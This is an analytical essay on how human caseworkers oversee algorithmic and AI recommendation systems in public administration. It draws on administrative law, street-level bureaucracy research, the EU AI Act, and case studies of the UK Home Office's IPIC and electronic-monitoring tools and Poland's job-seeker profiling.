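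An official who consults an AI system still has the required rank and answers to a superior. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggests that the legal power to decide may not be a significant issue when an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid. Courts have long let officials take advice, provided the adviser does not dictate the result. But they have found that a Home Secretary acted unlawfully by serving as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

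According to Sales, using AI could be lawful if the human can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. The benefits agency's caseworkers might fail this test because they need the team leader's approval to depart from a recommendation. Caseworkers who confirm flags without examining the claims would also weaken the original reasons for trusting them. Their skill contributes nothing to a decision they did not think about, and if a superior asks for an explanation, they can only report what the system recommended.

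Letting the system decide alone is harder to justify. Sales argues that nobody can assume Carltona extends from officials to automated systems, or that a statute allowing delegation to a person also allows delegation to a machine. Legislators will often not have considered automation when they wrote the statute. A public body should therefore first check whether it has the legal power to let a system decide.

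Illingworth had reached a similar position from *Oladehinde*, reading it to require that a minister consciously choose to devolve a decision and be able to reasonably accept responsibility for it. That is difficult if nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, or if it is biased. In the Bar Council essay's example, a recruitment algorithm that is right 90 percent of the time could be right about everyone in a majority that makes up 90 percent of applicants, and wrong about everyone else. Illingworth doubts that a minister could devolve decisions to a machine without being satisfied that its decisions were rationally explicable, fair and unbiased. The essay proposes a statute to require this, but leaves open whether the statute should also cover officials who decide with a machine's help.

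The best reply is that these arguments compare AI with an idealized official. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), points out that people decide on hunches, have prejudices they may not notice, and treat similar cases differently. Since 1941, American courts have mostly declined to question officials about how they reached their decisions. An agency can run an algorithm on thousands of past cases and count its errors, and Sales accepts that a well-built system can apply rules consistently and leave a good audit trail. A minister who has seen such tests may have better grounds for accepting responsibility for the system than for an official the minister has never met.

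This is a good answer to the view that only a person could deserve such trust. But it makes the trust depend on testing, so it helps only an agency that has tested its system and looked for differences between groups. Testing also cannot anticipate every case because, as Sales notes, someone may always present relevant circumstances for which the algorithm was not trained. Sales also notes that a mistake in an algorithm can spread quickly across many decisions. At the benefits agency, a fault in the system could affect every claim, whereas a careless caseworker affects only their own share.

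The reply is weakest when AI sifts cases before a person sees them. Williams illustrates how to measure errors with an imaginary system that must pick out the 14 suns in a set of 23 shapes. The system selects seven shapes, of which four are suns, and misses the other ten suns. A perfect human reviewer who checked only the system's selections would correct the three wrong ones but never see the ten missed suns. If the suns were exceptional immigration requests, ten people would lose their chance of the minister's attention even though the reviewer had made no mistakes. To find such requests, someone would have to check a sample of what the system rejected.

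*Davis* suggests a legal problem here too. If a system estimates how exceptional each person's circumstances are, and officials are instructed to refer every request that scores above 80, the system has made the evaluation that the High Court would not let officials make. The cut-off looks objective because any official can apply it without judgment, but that would not obviously solve the problem. The Court did not consider an algorithm, so this extends its reasoning and is not a holding.

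For most powers, though, the law requires less of the person at the top. If Carltona's reasoning covered the benefits agency, a decision to stop a payment could lawfully be the director's even if the director had never examined the claim. This would be so only if a suitable official made the decision and no statute required the director's personal judgment. The rule settles whose decision it is in law, but a claimant who wants to know whether anyone examined the claim would have to ask what the caseworker did.

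## Frontline discretion and how digital casework moves it

An agency's rules only partly determine what a caseworker does with a claim. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out, and that no employer can remove their discretion entirely. Software has since taken over much of the work he described. Researchers disagree about how much discretion frontline workers still have, which matters for AI oversight because a reviewer without any could not correct an AI system's mistakes.

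### How a routine becomes a policy

Lipsky's explanation starts from frontline workers' conditions, which often include vague or conflicting goals. As Zacka explains in *When the State Meets the Street*, they must interpret unclear directives, compromise between competing values and decide who gets scarce resources first. The benefits agency, for example, aims to recover overpayments but also to avoid leaving people without money for rent. No rule can settle every claim in which these aims conflict.

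Demand also exceeds what the workers can supply. Hiring more may not close the gap, because a better service tends to attract more people. Supervisors see little of the work. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, cites a rule from Jeffrey Prottas, another scholar of frontline work, that workers are under less pressure to comply when they know it is difficult or costly to find out what they do.

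Workers who cannot give every case full attention find ways to cope. They ration the service, for instance by making people wait or by not mentioning benefits they could claim. They judge who seems worth extra effort, often favouring the people most likely to succeed. They also develop routines, such as asking everyone for the same documents. Some routines involve colleagues. An employee of a French welfare office, whom Hupe quotes, said that staff with doubts about a file ask each other what they would do before going to a manager.

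Benefit claimants experience these routines as the policy. If one office always accepts a landlord's letter as proof of rent and another always demands a tenancy agreement, the two offices have different policies, even if their director believes they have the same one. Lipsky concluded that policy "is actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

Lloyd, Monaghan and colleagues found "cascading constraints and subsidiary discretion" across the senior, middle and street levels of English policing, rather than discretion that simply grows towards the bottom of the organization. They drew on interviews and focus groups with 221 people involved in diverting drug offenders, and on 354 hours of observation of stop-and-search. Similarly, in the benefits agency, the director chooses the system, the team leader decides what counts as a good reason to overrule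 it, and the caseworker decides how hard to look for such a reason.

### Granted, felt and used discretion

Workers may believe they have more or less discretion than the rules grant them. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, write that most research on frontline workers has concentrated on "felt" discretion, the freedom workers perceive. They also consider the formal discretion that rules create. Workers' actual behavior can differ from both.

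Suppose a care assistant's employer pays her two months' wages in one month. Her income looks too high, so the benefits agency's system flags her case and recommends stopping her benefit payment.

- *Granted discretion:* the rules allow the caseworker to propose an override, with written reasons.
- *Felt discretion:* the caseworker believes that the team leader rejects any proposal without a letter from the employer, so proposing one seems pointless.
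- *Used discretion:* the caseworker marks the claim as "awaiting documents", which delays the stop by two weeks, and phones the care assistant to suggest that she ask her employer to correct the pay record.

The log would show no override, although the caseworker may have prevented a wrongful stop. Someone who read only the rules would think the caseworker could easily dispute the flag, and someone who only interviewed the caseworker might conclude that nobody could do anything about it.

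Real caseworkers also find ways around their systems. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviews 21 empirical studies, including one of an American child welfare agency that used an algorithm called CANS. In that study, 80 percent of practitioners reported that the algorithm contradicted their expertise, and caseworkers manipulated the scores they entered to increase foster-care payments. They may sometimes have had good reasons, but nobody had granted them this discretion, and anyone who checked only the algorithm's outputs would have missed the manipulation.

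Whether an organization should welcome such behaviour depends partly on how it views the worker. In Hupe's comparison of academic traditions, lawyers tend to see discretion as authority that rules delegate, so a worker should stay within the rules. Economists see the worker as an agent whose interests may differ from the employer's and whom the employer cannot fully monitor. Sociologists put more weight on the worker's trained judgment. An economist would see obedience in a caseworker who never departs from the system, but a sociologist might ask whether the caseworker is exercising any judgment. Human oversight needs some obedience and some judgment, because the organization wants reviewers to follow its procedures and still contradict its system when the system is wrong.

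### From the street to the screen to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argues that computers had moved discretion away from frontline workers in some large public agencies. In one of its cases, the Dutch student grant system, officials originally decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a scholarship, and how much to pay. They knew most of the students, sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts.

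This personal knowledge did not always make the decisions fair. Officials decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could also pay for an education.

In the mid-1960s the department began to use computers, at first mainly to store information and print decisions. As the computers took over more steps and the number of applicants grew, the department had to formalize how it assessed them. It was becoming what Bovens and Zouridis call a *screen-level bureaucracy*, in which officials deal with people through a computer or with one in front of them, enter data into fixed templates and follow digital decision trees. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software makes nearly all the decisions, and the key people are system analysts and software designers.

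| Type of bureaucracy | Who has most discretion over a case | What it would look like in the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | The official who deals with the person, subject to checks by superiors | A caseworker interviews the claimant and judges whether there was an overpayment |
| Screen-level | The official, within limits that the software sets | A caseworker reads a flag and either confirms it or sends it to the team leader |
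| System-level | The people who design the software and write its rules | The system stops payments itself, and staff deal with exceptions and complaints |

The benefits agency in the running example is a screen-level bureaucracy. If its caseworkers confirmed every flag, it would in effect be a system-level one, even though five people would still appear to be reviewing claims.

Designers gain discretion because somebody has to turn a general rule into exact instructions. The care assistant's problem may come from a decision to count wages in the month her employer pays them instead of the month she earns them. Somebody also chose how likely an overpayment must be before the system flags it. A lower threshold would produce more flags for the same five caseworkers.

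Such choices can also limit what a reviewer can understand. Currie and Stewart, in *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, describe a project to predict repeat reports of child abuse or neglect in New York City. Staff chose a model that put predictive accuracy ahead of explainability. This may have been reasonable, but it left anyone who later had to question a prediction with less information about how the model had reached it.

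Some discretion moves even further from the frontline than the design team. At Estonia's unemployment insurance fund, according to Putri and Syahrina, the law is so strict that only the people who write it have discretion. Putri and Syahrina also argue that employers, landlords and tax authorities shape welfare decisions by supplying data, even if they do not think of themselves as decision-makers. In a British example from Well and colleagues, Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, automatically adjusts payments using employers' earnings data. Claimants who could prove the data was wrong still had to wait weeks for the correct amount.

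Managers gain too, because software makes frontline workers easier to observe, and their freedom depended partly on not being watched. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study of Brazil's environmental military police, whose officers moved from face-to-face policing to work with data analysis and GPS tools. Commanders could then follow the officers' actions on digital dashboards. But such monitoring may miss how workers reach their decisions. In Dutch subsidy allocation, Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) found that the monitoring system recorded workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used.

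Frontline workers seldom get an equivalent say in the design. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* (2025), a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, reports that the developers of these systems rarely involve caseworkers directly. Caseworkers may therefore have to review outputs that depend on design choices they had no part in and may not know about.

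### Whether technology curtails discretion

In a 2015 review, the political scientist Aurélien Buffat described a debate between "curtailment" and "enablement". Bovens and Zouridis are on the curtailment side. Once software applies fixed criteria, a worker has fewer judgments to make and may have nowhere to record a fact the designers did not anticipate. This can be an improvement. The student who could sew would have been better off if a computer had decided her case without taking her sewing into account. Bovens and Zouridis thought technology had almost perfected the implementation of the law, though they worried about difficult cases and about who would control the designers.

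Some researchers argue that technology supports frontline discretion by giving workers better information and relieving them of routine tasks, which leaves more time for cases that need judgment. Goldsmith and Yang point to Danish job placement services, where caseworkers could accept or reject an AI system's suggestions and use its information in conversations with clients. Well and colleagues found that ALLEGRO, the IT system for Germany's unemployment benefit, still allowed broad human discretion. It did not use historical data to assess people's risk, but it increased surveillance by sharing claimants' data with other agencies.

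The sides disagree partly because they study different work. A database can hold most of what matters for a standard student grant, such as parental income, but it is much harder to record whether a child is safe at home. Later reviews have therefore moved away from a single answer. Putri and Syahrina use a third category, "continuation", for workers who keep their discretion by adapting to a system, ignoring it or working around it.

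They found that digital tools curtailed discretion mainly in social welfare and employment services, where officials often had to sort people into standard categories. In Sweden's public employment service, officials formally made the final decision but faced strong restrictions on departing from the algorithm's recommendation. In permits and court work, the tools enabled discretion but also curtailed it somewhat, and in policing, discretion continued.

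This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Of the 21 studies, 13 concern social welfare and public health, one concerns policing and one concerns the courts. The policing study examines Dutch national security advice, which is very different from patrol work. Findings also differ within sectors. Staff at Portugal's employment service kept much of their discretion, probably because the system was immature, poorly integrated and used data from 2009 and 2010. A worse system may leave staff more discretion because people don't trust it.

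Reviewers can also draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Several Swedish municipalities use software to automate routine steps in social assistance. Goldsmith and Yang report that this let caseworkers in Mölndal focus on their clients and gave those in Malmö time for more frequent follow-up meetings. Putri and Syahrina report that such systems reduced caseworkers' direct contact with citizens and weakened their understanding of citizens' circumstances. Both could be true if automation removes the first meeting, where a caseworker learns about a new claimant, but frees time for later ones.

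A tool can count as enabling someone's discretion even when it makes their judgment worse. In a Dutch court experiment, paralegals used a tool that helped them prepare cases and predict the judge's decision. Their predictions were right 67 percent of the time without the tool and 48 percent with it. Putri and Syahrina still place court work under enablement, because people could check the tool's suggestions and judges kept the final decision.

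AI can also reinforce the coping habits that Lipsky described. Goldsmith and Yang note that employability scores in Swiss employment services nudged caseworkers towards clients who were easier to help. The caseworkers kept their formal discretion, but the scores made it easier to sort people in a way that left the neediest behind.

The argument that digital casework curtails discretion seems strongest where officials must sort many people into a few fixed categories, as with the benefits agency's flags. But even there, the care assistant's caseworker kept some discretion by using "awaiting documents" in a way nobody had planned.

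### Tools that draft and summarise

Most of this research concerns software that scores people or applies rules to them. Generative AI does other work, such as summarising files, drafting letters and answering questions about eligibility. Goldsmith and Yang are hopeful about it because workers can question it in ordinary language and refine its answers. They argue that AI could give agencies both more discretion and more accountability, which they previously had to trade against each other. In their example, a social worker helping a family with several social and economic problems uses AI to analyse past data, case notes and available assistance before deciding what to do.

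Their paper is conceptual, and its direct evidence about generative AI is limited. One study they cite found that people who repeatedly worked with a generative AI tool came to understand its limitations and their own assumptions better. Another found that workers in various sectors had taken on checking generative AI output and overriding it where necessary. These findings make the optimistic view credible but do not show that caseworkers reach better decisions about claims.

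An AI summary can hide choices from the caseworker who is supposed to make them. Suppose the care assistant's file runs to forty pages and includes an old note that her employer often pays late. If the summary omits the note, the caseworker can still propose an override but has no obvious reason to. An engineer's fixed rule treats every file alike and can be looked up, whereas a language model may omit different things from different files without anyone having decided what to leave out. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that AI remains opaque even when a model writes out its reasoning.

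Letting AI write the letter is less risky once a caseworker has read the file and made a decision. In the benefits agency, where only disagreement requires written reasons, a drafting tool's effect on discretion would depend on what its designers made it draft by default. A tool that drafted reasons for disagreeing could make overrides easier. But if it automatically drafted a letter confirming each flag, caseworkers could agree with one click and would have to start again to disagree.

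Generative AI also makes workers easier to supervise. Goldsmith and Yang expect managers to use AI to search records, compare decisions with protocols and spot deviations quickly. This could expose arbitrary treatment, such as some Dutch students received. It could also discourage a caseworker from making a justified exception, because it would show up as a deviation. Goldsmith and Yang warn that workers may trust the technology less if they see it as an instrument of control.

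Some choices happen before any caseworker is involved. Putri and Syahrina note that chatbots and screening tools increasingly stand between citizens and frontline officials. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone they do not qualify, they may never file a claim for a caseworker to review. AUTO-WELF found that many caseworkers felt they were losing the specialist knowledge their jobs had required. Its brief covers tools from simple decision trees to large language models, so generative AI may not be the main cause.

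For now, generative AI seems more likely to save caseworkers time than to give them discretion. Whether they regain any discretion depends on how that time is used. Caseworkers could spend half an hour saved on letters reading original files, but a manager could instead assign them more claims.

### The frontline worker as the AI Act's overseer

In 2022, while the AI Act was still a proposal, Jorge Constantino used the theory of street-level bureaucracy to criticize it. Constantino (2022), in *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, argued that the article on human oversight might not succeed in organizations such as police departments, and that its failure could harm fundamental rights. With the steps that Lipsky's theory supplies, the argument runs like this:

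1. Article 14 protects people only if a human overseer notices a system's errors and acts on them.
2. The draft put little emphasis on what the overseer was responsible for doing.
3. In a police department or benefits office, the overseer is often a frontline worker.
4. Frontline workers deal with unclear goals and excessive demand by developing routines.
5. If the law leaves their oversight duties vague, their routines will determine how they oversee the system.
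6. Routines that help workers get through their cases may let harmful errors pass.

The adopted Act partly resolves the complaint about vague duties. The commentary *Human Oversight* notes that the 2021 draft put its call for overseers with competence, training and authority in a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes a law's binding articles. It also warns that overseers could argue that Article 14 regulated only the designers. Article 26(2) of the final Act is binding and requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and it adds "support" to the list.

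Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, also reads the two articles together, because controls in the software are pointless if nobody has the job of using them. The final Act still does not explain what makes oversight "effective" or what overseers must do to achieve it. Constantino also notes that a deployer might deny responsibility by blaming the provider for not building the necessary controls. The chapter's partial remedy is the duty to ensure AI literacy, which lawmakers have since weakened.

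The Act therefore does more to specify who should oversee a system than to change the working conditions that produce routines. Other critics argue that oversight rules assume too much about people in general. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published the complaint that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers.

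The best objection to Constantino's argument is that the discretion which produces routines also lets workers notice when a case does not fit them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws on the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who compare frontline workers with algorithms. A worker can reflect on an unfamiliar case while deciding it, but an algorithm applies what it has already learned and can improve only with new data, too late for the person it misjudged. On this view, an organization should want a frontline worker as its overseer, because a senior official who never meets claimants would be less likely to recognize an exception.

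Some evidence suggests that this kind of judgment helps. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) used machine learning to study how caseworkers placed homeless people in different services. The caseworkers had no predictions to consult, yet their discretionary choices tended to improve people's expected outcomes, especially when they moved someone from emergency shelter to transitional housing. But places were limited, so moving one person up could require moving another down, and the caseworkers mostly used their discretion for less vulnerable people. They may have been directing places to those who would benefit most, or doing the kind of sorting that Lipsky described. The study did not test whether they would have spotted an AI system's mistakes.

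The objection refutes any claim that frontline workers are bound to be poor overseers. It is weaker for screen-level work, because people need information from outside the system to notice that its output does not fit the case. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, describes how the first contact in Rotterdam's work and income department changed from a personal meeting to an online form. Staff still meet benefit recipients, but they now spend much of their interaction collecting information, filling gaps and correcting errors in the city's records.

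A caseworker who had met the care assistant might remember her complaining about late wages. A caseworker who sees only a flag, an income figure and a recommendation could find nothing wrong, even with full authority to override the system.

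## Who has the power to disagree with the system

The third claim in the argument about the benefits agency is that reviewers lack the time or the power to disagree with the system. Campaigners obtained documents that the British and Polish governments had wanted to keep private, and these allow a close look at reviewers' power in two systems, one for immigration enforcement in Britain and one for job seekers in Poland. In both countries, frontline officials could formally reject the software's recommendations, but disagreeing often took more effort than agreeing, and some decisions needed a second person's approval.

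The software in both countries applied rules and scores that people had written, without machine learning. It was simpler than a modern AI model, but the officials who used it had the same job of deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

### How a case reaches a Home Office caseworker

The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends enforcement steps against people subject to immigration control. The department first piloted it in 2016. Much of the public information about it comes from *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a legal complaint by the London campaign group Privacy International. The complaint relies largely on training manuals that the Home Office released with heavy redactions. Privacy International opposes how the Home Office uses the tool, so its descriptions of the manuals are more reliable than its conclusions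 about them.

A case moves through IPIC roughly as follows:

1. The software applies a set of "business rules" to Home Office records, which include people's nationality, criminal history, health markers and any barriers to removing them from the country. It selects people who seem suitable for a particular step.
2. A user with manager access creates a working group for that step and assigns caseworkers to it.
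3. In some versions, filters such as age and nationality determine which recommendations the caseworkers see first.
4. A caseworker opens a recommendation and sees tabs on the person's documents, family status, vulnerability and other circumstances.
5. The caseworker accepts the recommendation or rejects it. Most versions also allow the caseworker to put it on hold, for instance to consult a manager.

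The steps vary in seriousness. One version recommends people who could report to the Home Office digitally. Another selects people whose details the department might share with other agencies, which could then charge them for hospital treatment or stop their benefits. In a reply to the immigration inspectorate, the Home Office also listed detaining people when they come to report as a possible step.

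The manuals give caseworkers little guidance on judging a recommendation. Some tell them to check the main casework databases first. The manual for digital reporting tells them to check the person's details and accept only recommendations that the tool made appropriately, but it does not explain what would make a recommendation inappropriate.

In IPIC, the word "manager" "only relates to the level of access that a given user has", according to one manual, so a manager is not necessarily a senior official supervising a junior one.

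### What accepting and rejecting require

Caseworkers can reject a recommendation without asking anyone. They must give a reason, though, and they need not give one for accepting.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Choose one from a menu, with a text box for reasons not on the list |
| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework systems | Update other systems so that the tool does not recommend the same step again |
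| Time to change the decision, in most versions | 5 days | 20 days |

Privacy International considers such features "design nudges" towards acceptance. The Home Office disputes that staff are under pressure to agree. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a freedom of information dispute about the tool, records the department's statement that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action is not appropriate. The department added that accepting a recommendation does not trigger anything by itself, because staff must still enter the action in the casework systems.

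The ICO accepted this explanation, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not whether caseworkers' reviews were meaningful under data protection law.

Judging by the manuals, rejecting seems to take little extra effort. Choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds, and accepting also creates work. The Home Office has a legitimate use for the reasons, which it collects to find faults in its rules and data. But without a reason for acceptance, nobody reading the record later can tell whether the caseworker studied the file or just clicked through it.

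Managers can generate reports on everything staff did in IPIC over a week, a month or six months, and can search to see whether caseworkers accepted or rejected the recommendations for a particular person. In the version for sharing details with other agencies, managers must check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, and they can reverse either decision. This power to reverse decisions seems to conflict with the Home Office's statement that the final decision "always rests with the caseworker".

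The manual for that version tells managers to alert the team responsible for the business rules if caseworkers have rejected "too many" cases. It does not define "too many", and Privacy International describes no similar alert for acceptances. The instruction makes sense as quality control, because many rejections suggest that a rule is faulty, but a caseworker might interpret it as a warning not to reject too often.

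IPIC is therefore weak evidence that reviewers lack the power to disagree, because its caseworkers have that power and can use it easily. The manuals do not show how often they use it or whether anyone has suffered for it.

### Moving someone off an ankle tag

The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool gave caseworkers less freedom. The department must electronically monitor people on immigration bail who face deportation, unless this would breach their human rights or be impractical. It reviews each person's GPS monitoring every three months. From November 2022, a caseworker entered case details into the tool, which produced a "red" recommendation to keep the person on an ankle tag or a "green" one to move them to a handheld device. The handheld device also tracks people around the clock and prompts them to scan their fingerprints several times a day, but they do not have to wear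 it.

The tool gave each person a harm score based on their offence, and the score set a minimum period on the ankle tag. Someone with a score of at least 400, typically after a six-year sentence, would wear the tag for about 12 months and then carry the handheld device for about 30. Privacy International found no sign in the training materials that anyone reviewed the score itself.

A caseworker could record that someone's vulnerability, such as a serious health problem, justified a change of device. The tool then required confirmation that an official at Grade 7 or above had made the request. Grade 7 is a management rank below the senior civil service. A caseworker who decided that the vulnerability did not justify a change needed no confirmation and went on to enter the person's record of compliance with bail conditions.

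An authorising officer also had to approve every move off the ankle tag and could send the case back to the caseworker for changes. The requirements for keeping someone on the tag were looser.

| Decision | Whose agreement the caseworker needed |
|---|---|
| Keep the ankle tag | An authorising officer checked quality, but perhaps not in every case and perhaps without power to change the result |
| Move to the handheld device | An authorising officer had to approve |
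| Move to the handheld device because of vulnerability | An official at Grade 7 or above had to make the request, and an authorising officer had to approve the move |
| End GPS monitoring | Unclear; the tool could not recommend this |

These approval rules depended on the outcome, not on whether the caseworker agreed with the tool. A caseworker who followed a green recommendation needed an authorising officer's approval, but one who rejected it and kept the tag may not have needed it. Caseworkers who wanted to maintain monitoring could also select "other" on the form when none of the listed high risks applied. They could therefore depart from the tool more easily to be stricter than to be more lenient.

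Ending GPS monitoring altogether was harder still. The training materials told caseworkers to consider whether someone still needed monitoring, but gave no guidance on how to decide this after the tool had made its recommendation. The standard forms that Privacy International obtained covered only keeping someone on a device or moving them to the handheld one. Caseworkers may have had the authority to recommend ending monitoring, but they would have had to work out for themselves how to do it.

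It is unclear whether or when the Home Office stopped using the tool. The department said in September 2024 that it had discontinued the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. But in May 2024 it had told the law firm Wilson Solicitors in writing that staff had entered a client's details into a "support tool" during a review. Privacy International considers this a contradiction, but the published complaint redacts the date of the review, which could have taken place before August 2023. In its January 2025 bail policy, the Home Office still said that decision-makers "may have access to a decision support tool".

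Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025, according to its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The group argues, among other things, that human review of both tools is inadequate and that the Home Office may in some cases be making solely automated decisions. As of May 2026, it had reported no outcome.

### Poland's three profiles

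There is a count of how often officials disagreed with Poland's system for sorting job seekers, which the British documents lack. The system sorted people into three categories called "profiles of assistance". *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the sorting worked.

The software used 24 questions. It filled in eight answers from existing records, such as the person's age, education and length of unemployment. A counsellor chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. Each answer had a score, and the software combined the scores into two measures, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", which determined the person's profile.

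People in profile II could apply for the widest range of services. Those in profile III were not entitled to any regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones intended for them. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2 percent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

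Only the counsellor could correct the system's output, and had to type a justification to do so. A message on the screen said that the system recorded all changes. The labour ministry could see these changes. Local government ran the job centres, but the ministry controlled the software they all used.

The ministry reported in 2015 that counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. At the benefits agency, the same rate would mean changing about 70 of the 12,000 flags each month, or 14 per caseworker. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) put the share below 4 percent.

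About half of counsellors (49.3 percent) had changed a profile at least once, so they knew how to do it and had been willing to. Changes were still rare, and counsellors may simply have thought that most profiles were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the rarity partly to the written justification, which took time and could attract the ministry's attention. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and by December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, so explaining a change could easily take as long as the interview.

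### Disagreement that left no trace

Counsellors could also influence the result more easily by choosing which answers to enter. One question was about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and none of its 22 possible answers was homelessness. Some counsellors chose the closest answer. One entered "too much competition" if the main problem was that employers did not want people without an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was the person's hygiene.

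Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers. If someone was willing to commute three hours a day, but only for a good wage, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as readiness to travel. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they already knew the answer.

Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person was placed in profile III regardless of the automated score. They may have been right that the person was not ready to work, but the decision also cut the person off from most help. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had selected, and counsellors had instructions not to show them the questionnaire.

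A profile that a counsellor had steered by influencing the answers would appear in the statistics as agreement with the software. The 0.58 percent figure therefore understates how much discretion counsellors exercised, though they did not necessarily use it in the job seeker's favour. The official training materials also encouraged suspicion by allowing counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a "discrepancy" between a person's attitude and answers.

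The ministry made open overrides the harder way to disagree, even though they at least left a reason that someone could check. Changing an answer took no extra effort and left no explanation. Rules that burden only open disagreement can therefore hide disagreement from both managers and the people affected.

### Four influences on oversight

Psychological research often attributes low override rates to automation bias. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier studies concentrated on these cognitive limits and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers supervise a system. The article combines ideas from research on street-level bureaucracy, Lipsky's field, and research on how people use computers. It applies them to the Polish algorithm, using both quantitative and qualitative evidence.

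The study found that four kinds of factors shaped frontline oversight: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Facts already known about the Polish system suggest what each might involve:

- *Policy:* the government gave job seekers no right of appeal, so an error that the counsellor missed had little chance of correction.
- *Organization:* counsellors had large caseloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes, as the EDPS reported.
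- *Professionalism:* one experienced counsellor made a point of explaining confusing questions in everyday words, while others may simply have read them aloud.
- *Technology:* the software required a typed justification for a change and displayed a warning that it was recording the change.

The framework is useful because it separates causes that produce the same statistic. A counsellor who trusts the score too much and one whose manager forbids changes will both leave the profile unchanged. Training about automation bias might help the first counsellor but would not help the second.

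### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

When disagreeing with the system is harder than agreeing, errors can get through even if the reviewer is competent and has no bias towards the machine. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency believes that a flag has probability *p* of being wrong. The caseworker is willing to spend *v* minutes to get a claim right. Disagreeing takes *c* minutes longer than agreeing, and the team leader approves a proposed override with probability *q*.

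If the override goes through, the result is right with probability *p* instead of 1 − *p*, an improvement of 2*p* − 1. Because the team leader may refuse, proposing an override is worth the effort only if

*qv*(2*p* − 1) > *c*, or equivalently *p* > ½ + *c*/(2*qv*).

If disagreeing took no extra time, the caseworker would object to any flag that was more likely wrong than right. Suppose *v* is 20 minutes and *c* is 5. If the team leader approves every proposal, the caseworker objects only to flags that are at least 62.5 percent likely to be wrong. The threshold rises to 75 percent if the team leader approves half of all proposals, and to 100 percent if the team leader approves a quarter. At 100 percent, even a caseworker who is certain that a flag is wrong gains nothing by objecting.

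Real caseworkers do not calculate like this, and a good team leader would approve sound proposals more often than poor ones. But the model illustrates how the two obstacles compound each other. Having to write a justification may seem reasonable to a reviewer who expects approval, but it can be enough to deter one who expects a refusal.

The public cases also differ in how hard it was to disagree with the system. IPIC caseworkers needed no approval to reject a recommendation, and doing so seems to have taken little extra effort. Polish counsellors formally needed no approval either, but disagreeing took considerable extra effort, and where a manager prohibited changes, they had almost no chance of success. With the electronic monitoring tool, the difficulty depended on which way the caseworker disagreed. A caseworker who wanted to keep someone on the ankle tag against a green recommendation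 may have had less to do than one who agreed with it.

In the documented cases, reviewers usually had some authority to depart from the system, so the claim that they lack the power to disagree is too broad. The problem was sometimes that someone more senior held this authority, as with the Grade 7 official, and sometimes that using it was burdensome. An organization can truthfully tell a regulator that its staff are free to reject recommendations even when its procedures discourage them from doing so.

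### The case for making departures harder

An organization may have good reasons to accept some of these drawbacks. If any caseworker can override a system without explanation, two people with identical circumstances may get different results depending on who handles their case. A caseworker could also favour a friend or someone who made a better impression.

Poland had such problems before it introduced profiling. Frontline workers used to allocate help by judging whether people belonged to broad legal groups, such as the long-term unemployed or single parents. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, critics considered that system opaque. It varied by region and gave better access to people with more skills, who were easier to place in jobs. Requiring workers to justify departures from a common score was a reasonable response to those complaints.

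A second official's approval can also protect the public and the reviewer. If the Home Office moves someone off an ankle tag, that person might abscond, and a junior caseworker may be glad to share responsibility for the decision. The second official may notice that the caseworker has misread the file.

But these reasons support checking departures only if the favouritism and mistakes occur in departures. In Poland, counsellors could still favour or disadvantage people through the answers they entered. Profiling also moved favouritism to a later stage, when counsellors still had to choose whom to send on the limited number of programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that staff tended to choose the more promising candidates because the reform rewarded job centres financially for good results.

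Consistency is also less valuable if the system is consistently wrong. Every homeless job seeker faced the same omission in the list of 22 answers, and a rule that discouraged overrides would have made their treatment more uniform but no more accurate.

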